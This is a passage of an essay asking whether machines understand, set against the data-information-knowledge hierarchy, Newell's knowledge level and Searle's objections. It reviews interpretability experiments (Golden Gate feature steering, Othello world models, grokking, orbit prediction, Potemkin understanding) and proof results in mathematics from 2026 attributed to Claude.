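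The conclusion is harder to defend when Floridi and colleagues extend it to robots and systems with cameras. They argue that a robot has no direct contact with the world because it still processes digital representations of what its sensors register. But Marr described human vision as a series of representations too. If processing representations rules out direct contact with the world, people don't have it either. To distinguish people from robots, Floridi and colleagues need the further claim that people have experiences and robots don't. They do make this claim, but their diagram shows it only by omitting an arrow.

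They also treat what a model gets from tools, such as a search or a database, as more content, yet they define content as something people have written. If a model reads "30" directly from an automatic weather station, no person wrote that number. People designed the sensor, but the caretaker relies on their work too.

They prove that if both routes and the person's own experience single out the actual state of the world, the model's output counts as knowledge. They still deny that the model knows anything. The two claims are compatible, just as a textbook can contain knowledge without knowing anything. So we can't tell from an output's level in the hierarchy whether the machine that produced it understands it.

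### Knowledge that an observer attributes

The computer scientist Allen Newell thought that looking for knowledge at some stage inside a machine was a mistake. In *The Knowledge Level* (1980), an address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, he began by noting that engineers can describe the same computer by its electrical circuits, the bits the circuits handle, or the symbols a program handles. Newell proposed adding a *knowledge level*, at which the machine is an agent with goals, possible actions and knowledge.

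At what Newell calls the knowledge level, behaviour follows a single rule, the principle of rationality. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action. Newell defines knowledge as whatever an observer can attribute to an agent to predict its behaviour from this rule. If a friend knows where the restaurant is and wants to meet you there, you can expect her to turn up, even if you have no idea how her brain works.

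Newell argued that no part of a machine is its knowledge. For a chess program, the relevant facts include whether its queen can capture a pawn now, next turn, or if the bishop moved. An observer can't limit in advance how many such facts might affect a move, so the program can't store them all in a finite list. Instead, it has symbols, and processes that work out some of these facts as the game requires. An observer who says that the program knows the position is summing up what the symbols and processes can do together.

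Newell's account counters the claim that machines handle only data. A chess program handles symbols, and it also knows that its queen is in danger. Both descriptions can be true of the same machine at once, as with Marr's cash register. Knowledge in Newell's sense isn't made from data at a later stage, so his account doesn't support the claim that data, information and knowledge form a sequence either.

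Newell admitted that predictions at this level often fail. By his definition, somebody who knows the axioms of geometry knows everything that follows from them, but no real person does. Even complete knowledge of an agent may not be enough to predict what it will do. In a story that Newell retells, a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival, and her lover must open one of them. She signals to him which to open. The story ends without revealing her choice, and we can't work it out from what she knows and wants.

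A more serious objection is that attributing knowledge in this way is too easy. One can say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 21 degrees, knows that it is at 19, and so turns on the heating. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, wrote in 1979 that thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". Searle replied that if this were literally true, minds would be everywhere, and AI could no longer explain what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver. He added that his stomach also processes information at some level of description.

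Newell insisted that his levels are real, not just a way of looking at things. Some electrical circuits have no level of bits, for example, and whether a system has a knowledge level is likewise open to investigation. But he also said that a knowledge-level description is useful for all computer programs, so he can't easily deny that a thermostat has a knowledge level.

It is more helpful to ask what we gain by saying that a machine knows something. The rule "it turns on the heating below 21 degrees" predicts everything a thermostat does, so saying that the thermostat knows the temperature adds nothing. No comparably short rule predicts a good chess program's moves, but we can predict many of them by assuming that it knows the position and wants to win. For someone who wants to predict a machine, then, attributing knowledge to it can be more or less useful.

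Searle asked instead whether the symbols mean anything to the machine, and successful prediction doesn't show that they do. Newell's definition also doesn't require what the agent "knows" to be true. With a faulty sensor, the thermostat would "know" that a cold room is warm, so Newell's knowledge is closer to what philosophers call belief.

### Who checks the invoice?

Eduardo treats Ackoff's five categories as functions that software and the people around it perform together, rather than asking which of them a machine can reach. He applies this to a health insurer that uses several AI models to review claims. One model reads scanned invoices, another suggests billing codes, and another flags unusual charges.

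The model that reads invoices counts as knowledge, because it has learned how images correspond to text. The text it produces is data for the next model. So whether a piece of software "handles only data" depends on which step one means. This fits the view that data, information and knowledge are roles that things play at a given step.

Suppose an invoice shows $1,200 for a procedure that the insurer normally reimburses at $400. This could be fraud, but the model might have misread a digit, or the patient might have had a different procedure or more than one. For Eduardo, understanding means checking these possibilities, and wisdom means deciding what to do about the result and who has the authority to do it. He leaves it to people to refuse a claim or accuse someone of fraud. He also recommends keeping the checking separate from the model that produced the answer, since people can easily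 mistake a fluent answer for a reliable one.

This replaces a question about what machines are with questions an insurer can answer, such as who checks the reading of the invoice and how often the check catches a mistake, but it doesn't tell us whether machines understand. A program that compares the invoice with the medical report does part of what Eduardo calls understanding, though he says he is not claiming that such systems understand as a person does.

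### The arguments without the hierarchy

The argument that machines cannot understand does not need the pyramid. If understanding requires something that machines lack, then machines don't understand, and it adds nothing to say that they handle only data and that understanding lies at a higher stage. The argument depends on what machines lack, and critics disagree about that. For Searle it is meaning, which no program supplies by itself. For Floridi and his co-authors it is mainly experience of the world. For Ackoff it is personal values, which only wisdom requires.

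Each answer needs its own defence, including the common one that machines lack consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle connects understanding with consciousness, but that not everyone accepts the connection. Those who reject it can hold that a program might understand language without being conscious, and that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding language. Proof that no computer is conscious would therefore show that none understands only if understanding requires consciousness, and the hierarchy doesn't mention consciousness.

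The argument that machines can understand does need the hierarchy, because it gets from a large amount of data to knowledge only if the sequence claim is read as a guarantee. That reading is false. Without that guarantee, a supporter has to show for each system that its answers are true, that they are right for good reasons and not by luck, and that the system is more than a store of correct sentences.

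Distinctness supports the sceptic more than the hierarchy's other four claims do, because it implies that storing a log is different from understanding it. But a clerk can also copy a report without understanding it, if it's in a language she can't read, and nobody concludes from this that clerks cannot understand.

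## What do experiments on language models show about levels of representation?

A clerk who copies a report in a foreign language without understanding it may produce the same page as one who understands every word, so the page alone doesn't show whether the clerk understood it. With a language model, researchers can examine more than the output, because they can record and change any of the network's internal states.

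A language model is a network whose connection strengths, called weights, start out random. Training adjusts them billions of times, each time making the token that actually came next in the training text slightly more probable. When the trained model processes a new text, each layer of the network turns it into a list of numbers, the layer's activations. To find out what the activations stand for, researchers often train a *probe*, a small separate program that tries to predict some fact about the input from the activations alone. A *sparse autoencoder* instead breaks the activations down into a few items from a very long list, without anyone deciding beforehand what the items mean. Both tools show what researchers can read from the activations. To learn what the network uses, researchers strengthen part of the activations (*steering*) or delete it (*ablation*) and see how the output changes.

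Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use such findings to argue against the view that language models only track which words tend to follow which. They propose three tiers of understanding:

- Conceptual understanding: the network has a single internal state, called a feature, that responds to one thing under its many descriptions.
- State-of-the-world understanding: the network connects features in ways that match the facts, such as Michael Jordan with basketball, and can update some of these connections as the facts change.
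- Principled understanding: a compact part of the network, called a circuit, computes answers by a rule, so that the network no longer needs memorised cases.

If we treat the experiments below as evidence of understanding, we assume that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. Many epistemologists agree, but a reader who thinks that understanding requires consciousness can accept every result and still deny that the models understand.

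### One feature for one bridge

In the best-known feature study, published in 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then available to the public, and found millions of features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was the bridge's name, a phrase such as "the colored bridge in SF", a description in another language or a photograph. They also checked whether the feature represented bridges or famous landmarks in general, and found that its strongest responses came only when the input concerned that particular bridge.

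They then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model normally said it had none, but with the feature turned up it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

Beckmann and Queloz accept that a feature could track the bridge without representing it, as the puddle beside the weather station tracks the heat. For the feature to represent the bridge, the network must use the feature, as steering shows it does, and the feature must be able to be wrong. For the second condition they rely on the philosophers Mollo and Millière, who argue that training gives internal states a function by keeping those that help with prediction. If a feature's function is to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge, responding to the Brooklyn Bridge is a mistake. One can object that training rewards predicting text, so the feature's function may be to track talk about the bridge,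 but most people who have a concept of the bridge have never seen it either.

Later work has made sparse autoencoders look less reliable. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that the autoencoders also find interpretable features in networks whose weights are still random, which cannot have learned anything. A feature that looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence by itself of what a model has learned. The steering result is stronger evidence because it concerns how the trained model uses the feature.

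### A board that the model never saw

Othello is a game for two players, black and white, on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

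Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). The model received only the names of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5", without the rules or a picture of the board, and had to predict the next move. To rule out memorisation, they removed all games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, from one training set. The model trained on that set still predicted legal moves in those games.

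Li and colleagues then trained 64 probes, one per square, to classify the square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, did badly. Probes that were small neural networks got as few as 1.7 percent of the squares wrong. A sceptic could object that such a powerful probe had computed the board state itself instead of reading it from the activations.

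Nanda and colleagues answered this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They trained linear probes to detect whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and these probes were almost always right. This code suits the network because it makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players. It also explains the earlier failure to read colour. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, so reading its colour means comparing two facts. A controller that could read only one column of the two-digit rain log faced the same problem.

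Both teams also changed the network's activations to flip or erase a disc on its internal board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one. This is the best evidence that the model uses the board it represents.

The result has held up for other models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with seven families of models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and Beckmann and Queloz report that these learned strikingly similar representations of the board. But the model doesn't always rely on this representation. Nanda and colleagues found that its influence fades in the last moves of a game, perhaps because few squares are left and a rough rule takes less computation. Others found neurons that apply local rules, such as updating certain squares only after a move to A4, and neurons that track how far the game has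 gone.

The network's board may also be less complete than the probes suggest. Vafa and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), trained Othello models further to output the whole board. Some of the boards were wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true ones. Training a model to predict legal moves does little to make it distinguish two boards that allow the same moves.

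### From a memorised table to a rule

The experiment on the third tier uses addition on a circle, as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues used a circle of 113 numbers, from 0 to 112. On this circle 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. They trained a single-layer network on some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

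The network soon got every training sum right and nearly every test sum wrong, as one would expect if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the test sums rose to almost 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. It depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained network does. It treats each number as an angle. One step on the circle is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, so 55 is 175.2 degrees and 71 is 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 41.4 degrees, and that is 13 steps. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn returns to where it began. It then scores every possible answer c:

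score(c) = Σ cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) / 113)

The sum runs over five values of k, each with its own circle on which every step is k times as large. A single circle isn't precise enough, as two example values of k show.

| Answer to 55 + 71 | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 50 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | −0.94 | 0.06 |
| 22 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.87 |

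On the slow circle, 14 is 3.19 degrees from 13 and scores 0.998, so the two are nearly indistinguishable. The fast circle separates them clearly but gives 22 almost the same score as 13. When the circles' scores are added, only the correct answer gets a full score, and using five circles widens the gap between it and the other answers.

The network changes gradually inside, even though its accuracy appears to jump suddenly. At many points in training, the researchers deleted either the circuit for angles or everything else. They found that the circuit was already growing while the test results were still poor. The jump came later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been masking the circuit's effect.

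This account still stood when *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviewed the field in late 2026, though later researchers had added to it. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a second method, nicknamed "Pizza" in contrast to the "Clock", that networks also learn for the same sums. Grokking can also be reversed. Varma and colleagues explained it as a competition in which memorising becomes less efficient with every example, while the rule stays equally efficient however many there are. With few enough examples, memorising should therefore be more efficient. They predicted that a network that had learned the rule would lose it if training continued on a small set, and it did.

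Larger models also use circuits of this kind, alongside others. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 used one mechanism to estimate the answer as about 92 and others to determine its last digit (5) and its last two digits (95). Together these give 95.

### Planets without gravity

A network can predict well without finding the rule that generates its data. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on up to 20 billion tokens recording the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the orbits very accurately.

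They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law, by which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. A network's activations don't come with labels, so they looked at how it extrapolates. They gave it a few examples of a new task, predicting the force on a planet, and examined its answers for other cases. A network that based its predictions on Newton's law should learn the task easily, but this one didn't. When a program searched for a formula that fit the predicted forces, it found one that made no physical sense, and the formula changed with the sample of solar systems.

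Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits well without a law of gravity. He described the planets' elliptical orbits decades before Newton explained them, and it would be odd to say that he had no knowledge of the planets. The experiment shows that the network could predict the next position without knowing the force, but not that it lacked every kind of knowledge. Knowing the force matters for questions that the ellipse can't answer, such as what happens if the Sun loses half its mass. Networks that did better on such tests also did better after further training on new tasks that depend on the underlying law.

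*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks to the network's inductive biases, the kinds of solution its design and training favour, to explain why it failed. This fits the contrast with modular addition, where the rule gave correct sums with much smaller weights than the alternatives, and weight decay favoured small weights. A network that only has to continue an ellipse may never learn gravity, however many orbits it sees, because a simpler solution is enough.

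*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, reports a different gap, between stating a rule and using it. A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly can usually assume that the pupil will recognise one, because people who misunderstand haiku tend to get the definition wrong too. Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the same holds for language models. The title refers to the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

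"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 percent of the time. They then had to sort examples, write new ones and edit existing ones, and the results counted only concepts that the model had defined correctly. A score of 0 means that a model always applies such a concept correctly, and 1 means that it does no better than chance. The average was 0.55 for sorting and 0.40 for both writing and editing. Since guessing on a yes-or-no question fails half the time, 0.55 means a wrong answer in slightly more than a quarter of cases, which is far more than one would expect from a person who had just defined the concept correctly.

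These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the figures are not a guide to current systems. The gap still bears on the hierarchy, because the models had know-that (the definition) without reliably having know-how (its use). French-speaking children showed the reverse, choosing the right article years before they could explain why. Together, the two cases support treating know-that and know-how as distinct, but not the idea that one always comes before the other.

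### A counterexample from December 2026

People who deny that language models understand anything often say that systems trained on text can only rearrange it. The mathematics of autumn 2026 is a good test of this claim, because a computer can check a proof regardless of who wrote it.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published an answer to the invariant subspace problem. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains where the problem comes from. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation maps some line into itself. For example, the quarter turn that sends (x, y) to (−y, x) moves every ordinary line through the centre of the plane onto a different line. But it sends (1, −i) to (i, 1), which is i times (1, −i), so the line through (1, −i)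 maps to itself. Such a line is an invariant subspace, and mathematicians use invariant subspaces to break a transformation into simpler pieces.

The question was whether something similar always holds in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, such as the space of infinite sequences whose squares add up to a finite number. The invariant subspace must be closed, meaning it contains the limits of its own sequences, and it must be neither the whole space nor just the zero point. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built transformations without such a subspace in the 1980s, but in more general spaces, where lengths need not come from an inner product.

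An internal Claude model found a transformation, built from blocks of small shifts, that has no closed invariant subspace except zero and the whole space. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The proof is also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof from the source files, and three separately written checkers accepted it. When the auditors removed the word "closed" from the statement, the checker correctly rejected the proof. Without that word the statement is false, because the multiples and sums of a vector and its successive images always form an invariant subspace smaller than the whole space.

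The model can't have copied this proof from its training text, because nobody had written one. Two papers from 2023 even claimed the opposite answer for Hilbert spaces. If "rearranging" means repeating or splicing together what others have said, the claim that models only rearrange is false. A critic may mean only that the model combined known methods and that its theorem was already implicit in the definitions. That is true, but it is also true of every theorem people have proved, including Enflo's.

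The case also doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone. Developers now train their models on more than text prediction, for instance by rewarding correct answers, and this additional training may explain much of the success.

Other results from the same autumn drew on existing text to different degrees. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude put Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof into a form that a computer can check. The work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. The main ideas were known, so it was closer to translation. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who had worked with Claude, published a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is more than 250,000 pages long, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann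 Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026).

Length matters to Beckmann and Queloz because they think mature understanding means covering many facts with few principles. A computer can check 250,000 pages, but no person is likely to take them in. The counterexample is short enough that the mathematician Cătălin Badea could publish a step-by-step explanation of it within days. Both proofs exist in a form a computer can check, but a reader can learn much more from the short one about why its theorem holds.

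A checked proof does not answer Searle's question of whether the symbols mean anything to the machine, since the checker uses only their form. The proof also does not show which mixture of circuits, rough rules and memorised methods produced it.

### Whether the tiers form an order

Beckmann and Queloz call their tiers a hierarchy and move "from concepts to facts to principles", mainly because the later tiers depend on the earlier ones. For example, a network can't connect Michael Jordan with basketball unless it has some state for each. This doesn't imply that the concepts appear earlier in training. The "mine" and "yours" features of the Othello model are useful only for representing the board, and the angles in the addition network are useful only for adding. In these small models, at least, the features and their uses more plausibly developed together.

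In grokking, the network memorised the answers before it could calculate them. This order resembles the textbook route from data to knowledge, but the rule for calculating the answers didn't develop out of the memorised table. Training built both from the same examples, and the rule developed while the network still relied on the table. The network then came to rely on the rule instead. Removing training examples can reverse this order, whereas the textbook hierarchy has no step in which knowledge turns back into data.

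Othello offers a better case for the sequence claim. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a model that first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to choose legal moves. So within a single prediction, the model goes from the list of moves to the state of the board to a decision. But the ability to do this was already in the weights before the game began.

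The tiers coexist in large models. Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, with no part of the network clearly controlling the rest. A model may contain a circuit that correctly detects whether an argument is valid, and still reject a valid argument because another mechanism responds to its implausible premises. Merullo and colleagues partly separated these mechanisms by identifying and removing weights that matter for only a few inputs. The models then became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of their ability to reason and to answer questions about a text they were given.

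That result fits poorly with the rank claim. The general machinery is more useful for working out a new sum or checking an argument, but saying when Marie Curie was born requires the stored fact, because no principle implies the date.

Inclusion works differently for rules and averages. The caretaker can't recover the July readings from their average, 27, but the addition network can recover all 12,769 sums from its rule, including those it once memorised. Every entry in the table follows from the rule, so a two-part description of the table needs only the model, with no details left over. A rule for Marie Curie's birthday or the weather on 14 July would leave almost everything to be listed as details.

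The tiers match data, information and knowledge only loosely. Tokens, if anything, are a language model's raw data, and they lie below all three tiers. Stored facts are roughly what Ackoff calls information, since they answer questions such as who and when, and a circuit that computes sums is close to what he calls knowledge, or know-how. His scheme has no level for concepts, although nobody could record a fact, or even a datum in a labelled column, without them.
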